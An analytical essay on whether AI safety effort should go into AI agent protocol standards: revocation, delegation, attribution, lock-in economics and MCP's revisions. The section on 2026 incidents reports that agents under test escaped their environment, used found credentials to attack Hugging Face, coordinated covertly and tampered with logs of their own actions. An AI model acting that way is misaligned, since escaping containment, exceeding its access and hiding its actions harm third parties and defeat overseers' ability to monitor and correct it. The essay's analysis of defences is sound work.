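# Is work on AI agent standards a good use of scarce AI safety effort?

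## What agent standards are, and who is asking whether to work on them

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a task by taking actions, such as calling a tool or contacting another agent. An agent standard is a published specification that many parties follow so that agents, tools and services from different makers work together. Companies began publishing these specifications in late 2024, and internet standards bodies, a US government agency and a UN agency have since started work on agent standards too.

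People who work on AI safety disagree about whether they should work on agent standards too. Some argue that the standards are still easy to change, and that a few people who care about severe or lasting harm from AI could add protections now that would be hard to add later. Others answer that the work is slow, that industry decides the outcome, and that the same people would do more good inside AI companies, on regulation, or on technical alignment (research into making AI systems do what people intend). Anyone choosing a job or a grant has to decide between these views, because time spent on standards can't go to the other work.

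### What a standard settles in one restaurant booking

A protocol is a set of rules for exchanging messages. It specifies what a message contains, who sends what first, and what each side does when something fails. It becomes a standard once many independent parties build to the same published version.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the internet's core protocols. In its *Agentic AI communications* (2026), an organiser of the IETF's early discussions on agents imagines a visitor to Shenzhen who asks a chatbot for restaurants, narrows the list and then wants to book a table. The visitor's agent has to deal with an agent belonging to another company, such as OpenTable. For this to work, either engineers at the two companies must write custom code for this pairing, or both companies must follow a common specification.

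The visitor's agent first has to find the booking company's agent and learn what it can do, a step called discovery. Under A2A (Agent2Agent, a specification for communication between agents that Google began in April 2025), the booking company publishes an "agent card", a structured description of what its agent can do and how to reach it, according to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026).

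The booking company wants to know whose software is calling. One way to find out is the Agent Name Service, which ties each agent to an internet domain that its operator controls and enters it in a public log. The receiving system can then check that the registration exists and that the agent holds the matching cryptographic key. *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation*, from It's FOSS, points out that the service covers only who the agent is. The receiving system still has to decide what the agent may do.

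That leaves delegated authority. The crude solution is for the visitor to hand over a password and a one-time code. The booking site then sees an ordinary human login, and if something goes wrong, its logs attribute the problem to the customer. Help Net Security's *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* (2026), an account of a product launch by the identity company Descope, contrasts this impersonation with delegation, in which every log entry identifies the customer and the agent separately. Descope has a commercial interest in the contrast, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has also seen people oversharing credentials with their agents, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026). Some companies refuse to let outside agents in. Amazon blocked Meta's personal agent Muse in September 2026,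 and JPMorgan Chase blocked outside agents from customer accounts a month later.

Proper delegation needs an explicit grant. According to Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*, Marie Eichholtzer, a digital specialist at the World Bank, set out in November 2026 what each grant should record: whom the agent acts for, who gave the authority, who holds it, which acts it covers and within what limits, whether the holder acts alone or jointly, whether it is still valid, and whether the holder may pass it on. For the dinner, the grant might let the agent book one table for four on Thursday and pay a deposit up to a fixed sum, but not see the visitor's other bookings or hand the job to another agent. Eichholtzer was discussing government services. She considered their existing systems strong at authenticating the person who approves an action, but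 said the check that a particular action falls within an agent's authority was still "to be built".

Then the visitor changes plans and wants to withdraw the authority. At an IETF meeting in July 2026, Pamela Dingle warned that starting a session is easy but revoking it is hard, especially if the agent is no longer available (IETF, draft *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF*, 2026). Presenters at the same meeting gave the example of a traveller who cancels a hotel but keeps the flight. The cancellation has to reach the right party, which may be several agents down the line, without affecting anything else.

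If the restaurant charges for a no-show and the visitor denies having booked, somebody needs records to work out which agent acted and on whose authority. Naveed Ihsanullah observed in July that sessions end and credentials expire, so an audit trail is worth building only if it leads to someone responsible for the agent.

Human approval comes last. The visitor should confirm a deposit before the agent pays it. The request can go to a phone, separately from the agent's own conversation, and show the restaurant, the time and the total. The IETF article raises the risk of prompt fatigue, and Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity programme, has warned of consent exhaustion. Both terms mean roughly that people who face too many requests stop reading them.

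A safety clause is a requirement added to a specification to reduce harm from agents, such as a way to revoke authority. Most of the clauses that safety people might want concern authority, revocation, records or approval. Much of the commercial interest is in discovery and identity, though those four depend on them.

### Two routes to a standard

The older route is consensus in a standards body, an organisation with a formal process for agreeing specifications. At the IETF anybody may submit a draft, and a draft has no formal standing, so a company that announces an "IETF draft" has announced only a proposal. People who want the IETF to take up a subject usually ask for a Birds of a Feather session, which the IETF's *Birds of a Feather (BOF)* describes as an initial discussion of a topic. *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben*, from Domain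 Brief, a German newsletter on internet domains, says the session is meant to show whether enough people will do the work and whether they can formulate a mandate. That mandate is the charter, which sets what a working group may and may not work on. Once the IETF's leadership approves it, the working group revises drafts in public until its chairs judge that there is rough consensus. After further review, the IETF publishes the result.

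The July meeting, which discussed a proposed group on communication between agents called agentproto, shows how much can depend on the charter. In a non-binding show of hands, 154 people favoured forming a group with the charter on display and 51 opposed it. But only 38 thought the initial scope was correct, while 124 did not. Participants also asked what an agent was, even though the proponents' *Agent Communication Protocols* (IETF, 2026) had defined it as an autonomous, adaptive software system that uses AI models to complete a specific task.

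On safety, Altanai Bisht objected that the charter excluded the behavioural security of agents, and Dingle listed revocation among the items the charter might be missing. Suresh Krishnan, one of the proponents, expected another IETF group, OAuth, to handle what an agent is authorised to do. The chairs took the charter back to the mailing list for revision. Anyone who wants to add a safety clause has to follow this stage closely, because if the charter excludes a subject, the group will have no document in which to put a clause about it.

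The newer route is to develop a standard through an industry foundation, a membership organisation that hosts open-source projects and specifications. A company typically writes the first version alone, releases it with working code and later hands it over to the foundation. People called maintainers then decide which changes to accept. MCP (Model Context Protocol), a specification for connecting AI applications to tools and data, began this way at Anthropic in November 2024. Maintainers can make large changes quickly. Rafael Granados, in the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* (2026), describes the 28 July 2026 version as a break with the standard as people had known it, above all for large deployments.

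Some work moves between the routes or starts outside both. The Agent Name Service began in 2025 as a draft sent to the IETF and moved to the Linux Foundation, a large host of open-source projects, in November 2026. In October 2026 Meta and the software company Sierra published a first draft of a Personal Agent Protocol, with Shopify, Stripe and Walmart among their partners. The Paypers' *Meta and Sierra develop AI agent protocol* reports that the protocol lets a customer choose between read-only and write access for an agent. This is a small safety provision, and Meta and Sierra settled on it before any standards body had input.

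### The venues in late 2026

MCP and A2A do different jobs. The visitor's agent could use MCP to read the visitor's calendar and A2A to communicate with the booking company's agent. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Projects* lists both. A2A joined the foundation in August 2026. Some earlier articles wrongly list it as a foundation project, possibly because the Linux Foundation, which directs the Agentic AI Foundation, already hosted it.

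Several groups within the IETF divide the work on agent standards. Slides that the IETF published for the July meeting assign discovery to a proposed group (DAWN), the identity of running software to an existing group (WIMSE), authorisation to OAuth, and sessions and an overall framework to agentproto. Another group, Web Bot Auth, works on cryptographic authentication for automated visitors to websites (Flanagan, 2026, *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*).

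The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, has so far hosted agent work in community groups, whose reports are not W3C standards. One such group met in autumn 2025, according to W3C's archive *public-agentprotocol@w3.org from November 2025 by subject* (2025). Another, the Semantic Agent Communication Community Group, has a draft charter covering identity, delegation, descriptions of what agents can do, and logs.

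| Venue | Work on agents | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic AI Foundation | MCP (agents to tools and data); A2A (agents to agents) | Versioned specifications with code |
| IETF | Authorisation, software identity, authentication of web bots; proposed groups on discovery and agent sessions | Internet standards, from chartered groups only |
| W3C | Community groups on agent protocols and on shared descriptions of identity and delegation | Reports that may feed later standards |
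| OpenID Foundation | Sign-in and identity, including a method for approving a request on a separate device | Specifications that build on OAuth |
| NIST | AI Agent Standards Initiative | Guidelines, research, consultations |
| ITU focus group | Trust and identity for humans and agents | Reports for other bodies to turn into standards |

NIST does not control any of the protocols in the table. Its *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* (17 February 2026) lists three pillars: helping industry develop agent standards and the United States lead in international bodies, supporting community-run open-source protocols, and researching the security and identity of agents. The initiative's stated aims are confident adoption, secure operation, interoperability and American dominance in the technology. Catastrophic risk is not among them, though work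 on security and identity could bear on it. A NIST paper on agent identity and authorisation, also from February, drew about 650 emailed responses. The agency is now looking for baseline requirements, starting with how to tell agents from people and how to establish that somebody has delegated authority.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, launched its focus group on 9 July 2026. The group issues no binding standards and passes its reports to the ITU's security study group or to other bodies. Anyone with a free ITU account can take part.

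Flanagan finds less direct duplication between the IETF and the W3C than the number of groups would suggest. But many proposals still compete within a single subject. Domain Brief counted about half a dozen for listing agents in the internet's domain name system alone. A newcomer who wants to work on revocation, for example, may find that no single venue is responsible for it, and that choosing a venue means betting on whose text will be adopted.

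### Where the question comes from

The idea that safety people should join standards bodies is older than agent protocols. Peter Cihon argued for this in a 2019 report on international AI standards, written with the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford. According to a summary by the Future of Humanity Institute, which hosted the centre at the time, he argued that standards could build trust between countries and between competing AI developers, keep attention on safety in research and deployment, and let developers share information about threats without disclosing everything. Existing institutions could then spread and enforce the standards globally. In his post *Supporting global coordination in AI development*, Cihon noted that the leading AI labs were largely absent from this work and urged people in the effective altruism community with relevant expertise to take part.

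O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung renewed the call on the Effective Altruism Forum, apparently in 2022 (NIST was still developing its AI Risk Management Framework, and a reader's comment cites a paper from that year). They argued that safety practices can become law through standards. Safety experts in industry converge on good practices, a private standards body writes some of these down precisely, and legislators who lack the expertise to draft technical rules refer to the standard instead. If governments will regulate advanced AI this way, safety practices that have not been made into standards may never become law. So they suggested that more safety researchers join standards bodies and serve on their committees. In a footnote they added that these researchers' time is very valuable and that "they should not reallocate it lightly". Cihon agreed with this caveat in a comment on the post.

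Both calls were about standards for safety practices, meaning how a developer tests, secures or governs an AI system. O'Keefe and colleagues say in another footnote that they are concerned with standards meant to improve safety, and that other standards, perhaps most, serve interoperability or cut information costs. MCP and A2A are among those other standards, since they were written so that products would connect.

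This both strengthens and weakens the argument. Companies must follow an interoperability standard to connect to everyone else, even if no law requires it, so a safety clause in one could spread further and sooner than a voluntary code of practice. But the standard has another purpose, and implementers who want a working connection have reason to leave out whatever the connection does not need. Agent standards also govern how systems interact after deployment but do not cover how developers train or test their models, which was much of what the earlier authors hoped to influence. The absence that Cihon saw in 2019 no longer applies to agent standards, since Anthropic and Google wrote the first versions of the two best-known protocols.

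The case for working on agent standards therefore has to be judged on its own, and it depends on several conditions. For example, a safety participant, someone in standards work mainly to reduce severe or lasting harm from AI, might want a clause that requires any service to stop acting on an agent's authority within a minute of that authority being withdrawn. The clause has to prevent harm much more serious than a lost dinner reservation. It has to last, perhaps through lock-in, where a design stays in use because no single user would gain enough from changing it to justify the effort. The work also has to be neglected. If an engineer at a large company would have written the same clause anyway, the participant's counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens with the effort and without it, is close to nothing. Finally, a newcomer has to be able to change the text, and to do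 so before companies have deployed the agents that most need the rule. The effort fails if any one of these conditions is not met. Even if all of them are met, the gain still has to exceed the opportunity cost, the good that the same people or money would have done in their best other use.

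## Trace how a clause in a protocol could reduce harm

A safety clause reduces harm only if five things happen. The people who control the specification have to accept the clause. Companies have to adopt the specification. They also have to build what the clause requires and leave it switched on. Later versions of the specification have to keep the clause. And when an agent does something harmful, the clause has to stop the agent, reveal what it did or show who was responsible. The chances of these steps multiply, so if any one is unlikely, the clause is unlikely to reduce harm.

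The one-minute rule for withdrawn authority is a useful clause to trace through these steps because it becomes hard to apply once several agents share a job. Suppose a manager lets an agent export customer records for an audit. The agent passes part of the work to a supplier's agent, which calls a storage service at a third company. Halfway through, the employer withdraws the manager's authority. Under the clause, both agents and the storage service should stop within a minute.

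### Revocation, from the draft to the harm

Somebody first has to define "stop." *ResidualAuth* (2026) discusses a case much like this one. The export must not run if the agent's permission depended entirely on the manager, but it may run if somebody else had independently granted the same permission. A service that checks only each agent's current permissions can't distinguish these cases, so it also has to track who granted what to whom.

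*VERA* (2026) requires a revocation to name the one delegation that has ended. Under its requirements, an agent with another valid source of authority should keep working, and an agent that has lost every source should stop, even if it belongs to a different company. A cruder rule that cut off everything downstream would be easier to write, but it would stop agents that other people are still entitled to use. Operators would then have a good reason to turn the rule off.

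The minute is a problem too, since a withdrawal may not reach an agent that is offline. For high-risk permissions, *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) recommends online checks and short-lived grants, which run out unless somebody renews them. Say each grant lasts a time L. After the employer stops renewing, the first agent can act for up to L. Just before its time is up it could issue a fresh grant to the next agent, which could do the same, so an agent n steps down could keep going for up to n × L. With one-minute grants and four agents, that's four minutes. The AOS design closes this gap with a simple rule:

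end time of the new grant ≤ end time of the grant it comes from

The whole chain, however long, then loses its authority within L. The drawback is that each agent must keep renewing its grant, 1,440 times a day if grants last one minute, and every agent stops if the renewal service goes down. An earlier design works in a similar way, according to *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026). Parent agents must keep proving that they are live. If certain assumptions about timing and cryptographic keys hold, this limits the "zombie window" in which their sub-agents can carry on without them.

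Even then, the storage service may have accepted the export before the grant ran out and still be working on it. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) therefore adds a duty to clear, block or re-authorise work that a service accepted under the old authority. So the one-line clause needs several pages of definitions, and its drafters may decide it isn't ready. At the IETF's July meeting, Stephen Farrell worried that the authorisation information that agents would pass around is very complicated, and that there was no proof of concept for handling it safely. He suggested waiting for others to produce one.

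A standard can also include a clause that requires very little. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a token that "should specify validity conditions, such as expiration time or revocation endpoints". A token that lasts a month and that nobody can revoke would satisfy this wording. That hardly matters in a research paper, but in a standard the "should" and the "or" would let every implementer skip revocation and still comply.

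The next step is adoption, which depends heavily on who already uses the specification. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that smaller and less well-known players may lose even with superior features. A mediocre revocation clause in MCP or A2A could therefore reduce harm more than an excellent one in a protocol that few companies use. Enthusiasm for drafting is a poor guide to adoption. At the IETF meeting in July, 137 people said they were willing to write or review drafts for agentproto, but only 42 said they would implement the protocols.

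The clause is probably most likely to fail after adoption, in product code, because a company that leaves out revocation sees no error. Information also gets lost between agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a coordinating agent that summarises a task and hands part of it to a sub-agent, which then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the user. In the export example, the storage service then couldn't connect the manager's lost authority with the job it is running.

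Every service in the chain has to cooperate because, as the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes, the services enforce the limits. If four companies each have an independent 80% chance of honouring a withdrawal, the chance that all four do is about 41%. Mandatory wording helps, but somebody also has to penalise non-compliance. HTTPS, the secure version of the web's basic protocol, had no central enforcer. It became the norm partly because browsers and search engines pushed for it, according to *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). Agent standards would need a large platform to refuse or slow down agents whose authority it can't check.

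Later versions of a protocol can undo a clause's benefits without anyone intending to weaken safety. One participant in the July meeting noted that the next version of MCP would remove sessions. A clause that revoked authority by ending the session would then have stopped working.

Finally, somebody has to notice a problem and withdraw the authority. The minute starts only then, so if nobody notices for a week, the agent can keep acting for that week. The clause also covers only agents that act on authority somebody gave them, so it wouldn't stop an agent that gets in through a software flaw.

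### What researchers propose, and what they have tested

The wider research case starts from the limits of training. Chan and colleagues compare training an agent to behave well with training drivers. Roads also need traffic lights and roundabouts. They call the equivalent for agents "agent infrastructure", meaning technical systems and shared protocols outside the agents that shape their effects on the world.

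"Infrastructure for AI Agents" describes three functions for the systems and protocols around AI agents. They can attribute actions to someone, for example by tying an agent to a legal person or linking sub-agents to the agent that created them. They can shape interactions, for example through a separate channel for agent traffic that a service could close if malicious instructions were spreading between agents. They can also help people respond to harm, through incident reports or by undoing an agent's actions.

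Some of these measures don't need a standard. Chan and colleagues note that oversight layers, which let a person or a trusted system reject an agent's action, and ways to undo actions are useful even if few others adopt them. Agent IDs and communication protocols work only when other parties recognise them. Chan and colleagues also consider oversight and undoing the most useful tools against misuse and misaligned agents. Someone working on AI safety who mainly fears misaligned agents might therefore do more by building an oversight tool at one company than by negotiating a standard among fifty companies.

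Standards look better suited to cooperation problems between agents. Hammond and colleagues' *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) covers these problems, and Chan and colleagues connect them with communication protocols and commitment devices, which enforce promises as an escrow payment does. In Chan and colleagues' most ambitious example, future agents that run AI companies commit not to build systems above some level of capability without sufficient safeguards, as long as the others do the same. Current working groups discuss far less ambitious measures.

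Protocol clauses do much less about gradual disempowerment, the concern of Jan Kulveit and co-authors that people will lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in institutions. Each step can be properly authorised, logged and open to revocation, but an institution that has come to depend on its agents may no longer be able to revoke their authority in practice. A standard could require a record of who delegated what, which might help people see the change coming but wouldn't give them a reason to reverse it.

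South and colleagues offer the most concrete design. It extends OAuth, a common method for giving one service limited access to an account at another, and OpenID Connect, which adds sign-in. The user and the agent each have an identity token, and a third token, signed by the user, refers to both and sets out what the agent may do. They emphasize hard limits on resources most, such as read-only access to a folder, because these still hold if somebody tricks the model or the model is misaligned. They leave for future work how reliably a language model can turn a user's plain instructions into such limits.

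These papers present arguments and designs. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* lists research directions without ranking them by priority. In the paper on IDs, Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments, in settings such as financial transactions, and want services to keep admitting AI systems without IDs.

Some pieces are further along. Companies have published protocols for payments by agents, and *Provable Authority* (2026) describes how Google's protocol ties the user's signed authorisation to the contents of a particular transaction. VERA has a prototype that checks revocations from signed evidence. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) reports testing a way to trace real agents without registering them all in advance. Whoever deals with an unknown agent feeds it text containing a distinctive marker, and AI vendors search their own records for that marker. Detection was near-perfect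 when nobody tried to evade it, and a subtler kind of marker resisted attempts to remove it. The test showed that the mechanism works, which is far from showing that it reduces harm. This kind of tracing also depends more on the vendors' cooperation than on a protocol.

### Would these clauses have helped in 2026?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an online repository for AI models and datasets. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. About 700 agents took part.

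A protocol clause would have done little to prevent it. Nobody had given the agents authority over Hugging Face's systems, so there was no grant to revoke. They used credentials that one of them had found, and shorter-lived credentials might have blocked that access. But they coordinated by using a file-sharing system as a message board, which no rule about A2A messages would have covered. OpenAI also ran the test without the safeguards it applies to its public products, so a clause that those products followed might not have applied to the test.

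Hugging Face detected the intrusion without any agent standard, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion on 16 July to an autonomous system of AI agents. But OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test. An audit clause might have helped there, but the agents also worked to tamper with the logs of their own actions, so such a clause is worth having only if the agents can't access the audit records.

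A clause requiring agents to carry their owner's name could have made a difference. Hugging Face knew that agents had attacked it but not whose they were. OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the breach affected its own data. Hugging Face had already replaced its compromised credentials, according to Security Affairs' *AI Agents Turned Into Attackers*. On 20 July OpenAI asked it to revoke credentials that had come up in an internal investigation. When Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, OpenAI realised that this was the same incident, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. With a named owner to contact, Hugging Face could have reached OpenAI days earlier. The difficulty is that the name would have had to stay attached to agents that left by a route OpenAI never intended.

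Agents under evaluation or in training also reached the Australian Medicare portal and, in cases that Anthropic disclosed, three organisations. How much a clause would have helped depends on how the agents got in. If they broke in, the reasoning about Hugging Face also applies here. If they used a public entrance, a service that required proof of authority could have turned them away, as long as it could tell an undeclared agent from a person. The ratings in the table are judgements based on this reasoning, and no investigator has tested them.

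| Incident | Prevention | Detection | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Little: faster expiry or revocation of credentials might have closed one route | Little: Hugging Face noticed unaided | Considerable: identification or a named owner could have saved days |
| Three organisations disclosed by Anthropic | Little if the agents broke in | Some, if the agents carried identification | Considerable, if the organisations could not tell whose agents they were |
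| Australian Medicare portal | Some, if the portal required proof of authority; little if an agent could pass as a person | Some, on the same condition | Considerable, if the agent's identification led to a named owner |

On this reading, a clause requiring a named responsible owner is more worth pushing for than one requiring fast revocation, at least against this kind of incident. In July, Naveed Ihsanullah asked the agentproto proponents whether they would treat lasting ownership as a gap in the standards, and the minutes record no direct answer.

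Attribution that finds an agent's owner within an hour can cut an attack short and let people correct a careless developer before the next attack. It helps very little after a harm that nobody can repair, so the case for the clause as a defence against severe harm depends on smaller incidents coming first and on somebody acting on them.

### How the chain can run backwards

Good standards make agents easier to deploy. South and colleagues present this as a benefit of their design, and Chan and colleagues expect that tying agents to accountable people would lower barriers to adoption. A bank that turns agents away today might let them in once it can check who sent them. If the main danger is that unreliable agents get access to too many systems too soon, a trustworthy way to delegate makes that danger arrive sooner. Someone working on the standard for safety reasons can reply that companies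 want it for commercial reasons and will get it anyway. That is a fair reply, but it also weakens that person's claim to credit for the standard's benefits.

Even a protective clause can make people less careful. Chan and colleagues warn that if users can easily undo an agent's actions, developers have less reason to build good oversight and users have less reason to pay attention.

Identity rules burden other people. In the design from South and colleagues, companies that provide sign-in, such as Google, could track a person's agents across services. Using a separate pseudonym for each service would reduce the tracking but complicate the system. The paper on IDs adds that governments could force companies to reveal who is behind an agent, and that someone who steals an ID could get its owner blamed. People who run their own agents might be locked out, or have to get an ID through a large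 provider. Chan and colleagues suggest a free automated service like Let's Encrypt, which issues certificates to websites, but leave the details open. A safety participant who asks for mandatory IDs without such a service would give the largest companies an advantage over everyone else.

A clause that requires agents to prove their identity doesn't make them safe, even if it looks like a safety measure. An agent with a valid identity can still delete a database. In Biometric Update's report of a November webinar, William Zhang of the World Bank compared running many agents to hosting a party for teenagers, where checking names at the door doesn't stop them wrecking the house.

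Weak assurance can be worse than none. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often made no checks. Chan and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Benjamin Edelman, which found that sites with TRUSTe's certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. An optional revocation clause could create the same problem. A company could truthfully advertise that its agents follow the standard while leaving revocation switched off, and a customer who would otherwise have watched those agents closely might stop watching.

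## Test whether early protocol choices last

The most persuasive reason to join standards work now is that early choices may be hard to undo. If thousands of companies build on a version of MCP or A2A that has no good way to revoke authority, a better clause written in 2030 might come too late. But if maintainers can rewrite a protocol whenever they have a good reason, someone working on safety loses little by waiting and can spend the next few years on something else. Economists have argued for four decades about when early choices last, and MCP now has two years of revisions to compare with their theories.

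### How an early lead becomes permanent

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur 1989) is the standard economic account of lock-in. Arthur had worked out the mechanics in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*. In the model, two technologies, A and B, compete for users who arrive one at a time in random order and choose once. Half of the users naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it.

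Say that a user who prefers B gets 4 units more from it, and that each earlier adopter adds 0.1 to a technology's value. This user will still choose A if

0.1 × (adopters of A − adopters of B) > 4

which means that A leads by more than 40 adopters. Users who prefer A were going to choose it anyway. So from that point everyone chooses A, its lead grows with every arrival, and B never gets another user. By the time A leads by 1,000, even someone who prefers B would lose 96 units by picking it. Arthur pointed out that small subsidies have no effect at this stage, though the same subsidy might have decided the contest earlier.

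Until one side pulls far enough ahead, the lead moves up and down at random, like a gambler's winnings on coin tosses. If the users who prefer A also prefer it by 4 units, each technology has an even chance, and the contest takes about 1,700 adopters on average to settle. If A starts with a lead of 20, perhaps because a large company promotes it, its chance of winning rises to about 74%. Stronger network effects settle the contest sooner. If each adopter adds 0.2 instead of 0.1, a lead of more than 20 is enough to settle it, and the average drops to about 440 adopters. Contests between agent protocols should be among the faster ones, since a protocol that nobody else uses is almost useless.

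In this version neither technology is better for everyone, so it doesn't matter much which one wins. Arthur also described a case in which the worse one wins. Puffert gives the numbers in *Path Dependence*, a survey of this debate. Technology A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 0.1 with each adopter, while B is worth only 4 at first but gains 0.3. With 90 earlier adopters, A would be worth 19 and B would be worth 31. But the first user picks A, and so does everyone after that, so B never reaches the 30 adopters it needs to catch up. A safety clause can be like B, because the first company must spend resources to build it and it becomes useful only when other companies honour it.

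### How often does this do real damage?

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, the best-known critics of the theory, replied that people can foresee such traps. Whoever owns B could sell it below cost at first and recover the money later, or the users could agree to move together. They argued that when switching would bring large gains, it usually happens, because somebody can profit from it. If it doesn't happen, switching probably costs more than it's worth. They knew of no proven case of people failing to fix a bad outcome when they could have profited by fixing it.

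Their argument with the economic historian Paul David over the QWERTY keyboard is the most famous part of this debate. David argued in 1985 that QWERTY won largely because typing schools happened to teach touch typing on it first. Offices bought the machines that trained typists could use, and learners then chose the keyboard that offices had. The Dvorak keyboard, introduced in the 1930s, was never widely adopted, although some experiments suggested it was far better. Arthur's working paper repeated a report that it was 35% faster.

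In 1990, Liebowitz and Margolis reexamined the experiments and found them dubious. They cited studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2% to 6%, too little to cover the cost of retraining typists. Puffert reports a later estimate of about 10% from the ergonomics expert Donald Norman, and notes that Liebowitz and Margolis did not address David's point about the typing schools. QWERTY is therefore decent evidence that an early accident can last for more than a century, but much weaker evidence that the accident did much harm.

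Britain's coal wagons are a better example of harm. The railways kept using small, outdated wagons until after the Second World War. According to Scott, whose research Puffert describes, replacing the wagons and the equipment around them would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56%. Scott also found that few coal users benefited from the small deliveries that another historian, Van Vleck, had cited in the wagons' defence. The railways couldn't replace the wagons on their own, because collieries and others owned many of them and regulations protected those owners. They would also have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone. The wagons were replaced only after the government nationalised the railways and the mines.

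A revocation clause could get stuck in the same way, because every company in the chain has to support it. No single company owns the chain, and no government is going to nationalise it.

Liebowitz and Margolis's argument is less reassuring here than it is for keyboards, because it depends on somebody being able to profit from the better design. Much of the benefit of a safety clause goes to people outside the transaction, such as customers whose records an agent would otherwise have leaked, and a software vendor can't easily charge them for it.

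But this point also weakens the case for hurrying, because drafting a clause early doesn't give a company a reason to implement it. Early work has an advantage over later work only when companies would accept a clause now but refuse it later because too many systems would have to change. A safety participant who relies on the lock-in argument should be able to name those clauses.

### Two internet protocols that were hard to fix

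IPv6 is the usual example of how hard it is to replace an early protocol. Every device on the internet needs an address, and the older system, IPv4, has only about 4.3 billion. The IETF published the first specification for IPv6, which has vastly more addresses, in December 1995. Thirty years later, only about half of Google's users reached it over IPv6, and the rest still used IPv4.

IPv6's designers did not make it directly compatible with IPv4, so a device with only an IPv6 address needs translation to reach a service with only an IPv4 address. A network that adopted IPv6 early therefore still had to run IPv4, and it saved little until others had switched. Meanwhile, engineers found ways for many devices to share one IPv4 address, which made the address shortage bearable and removed much of the pressure to switch. Something similar could happen with agents if companies get used to passwords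 and permanent keys before a proper way to delegate authority is ready.

Email took longer to fix, but the fix is more encouraging. The 1982 specification for sending email had no way to check that a message really came from the address shown as its sender, so senders were easy to forge for decades. The main remedies were SPF (2006), which let a domain's owner list the servers allowed to send its mail; DKIM (2007), which added a cryptographic signature; and DMARC (2015), which let the owner tell receivers what to do with messages that fail the checks. Many senders ignored them. In February 2024, Google and Yahoo began requiring all three from bulk senders.

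Each remedy kept email in place and used existing domain names to publish keys and rules. A gap in a protocol is evidently easier to fill if the protocol already has a stable name for whoever is responsible. Even so, the fix took more than forty years and needed two companies large enough to refuse noncompliant mail. Compliance can still be weak, since a domain's owner can use a DMARC policy to tell receivers to take no action against forged messages.

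### Five versions of MCP in twenty months

By contrast, the first version of MCP, dated 5 November 2024, had no authorisation framework. According to the Model Context Protocol (2025) changelog, the maintainers added one based on OAuth 2.1 in March 2025. They have changed it in every version since.

| Version | Authorisation | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | No framework | First published version |
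| March 2025 | Framework based on OAuth 2.1 | New transport; batching; labels for read-only or destructive tools |
| June 2025 | Separate roles for the service that issues a token and the one that accepts it | Batching removed; servers can ask users for information |
| November 2025 | New rules for finding the right authorisation server | Experimental support for long-running tasks |
| July 2026 | Credentials tied to the server that issued them | Sessions and opening handshake removed |

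Some of these changes fixed security problems. The June 2025 changelog from Model Context Protocol (2025) lists a requirement meant to stop malicious servers from obtaining access tokens. The maintainers also reversed mistakes quickly. They removed batching, which let a client send several requests in one message, less than three months after adding it.

The version of 28 July 2026 made the largest change. A client and server used to begin with a handshake to agree on a version and on what each could do. The server could then issue a session number, which the client had to include in every later request. A company running many copies of a server had to route each request to a copy that recognised the session. The maintainers removed the handshake and the session, so each request now carries everything the server needs. A server that has to remember something, such as the contents of a shopping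 basket, can issue its own reference and have the AI model pass it back.

This was a breaking change in very widely downloaded software. The release announcement put downloads of the protocol's main software kits at nearly half a billion a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts them above 400 million, four times the number at the start of the year. The figure of around 100 million that still circulates is out of date. It is close to the 97 million that AI Central's *Protocols in Production* reports for February 2026, which counts only two programming languages. Downloads overstate the number of users because automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly, but the change still affects a great many programs.

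A2A also changed by absorbing a competitor. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, which dealt with similar problems, had merged into A2A by August 2025, four months after Google introduced A2A. The merger shows that a company can still easily abandon its own design at this stage. It also fits Arthur's prediction that one technology takes the whole market. AI Central already considers the adoption of MCP and A2A largely settled.

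These two findings are compatible. Arthur's working paper distinguishes a fixed convention, such as a keyboard layout, from a technology that keeps changing as people use it. MCP seems to have locked in as the protocol companies use to connect agents to tools, while much of its content has stayed open to change. This is good news for safety participants, who can join late without having to promote a rival protocol. It also makes the lock-in argument less urgent than it looks from the adoption figures alone.

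### Why the maintainers could do it

The July release needed agreement from fairly few people. The maintainers locked the text on 21 May and allowed ten weeks for testing, according to the release-candidate announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Software kits for four programming languages supported the new version the day it came out, and executives at Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Cloudflare publicly welcomed it. If a handful of maintainers agree and the largest vendors update their products at the same time, most other developers get the new version through tools they already use.

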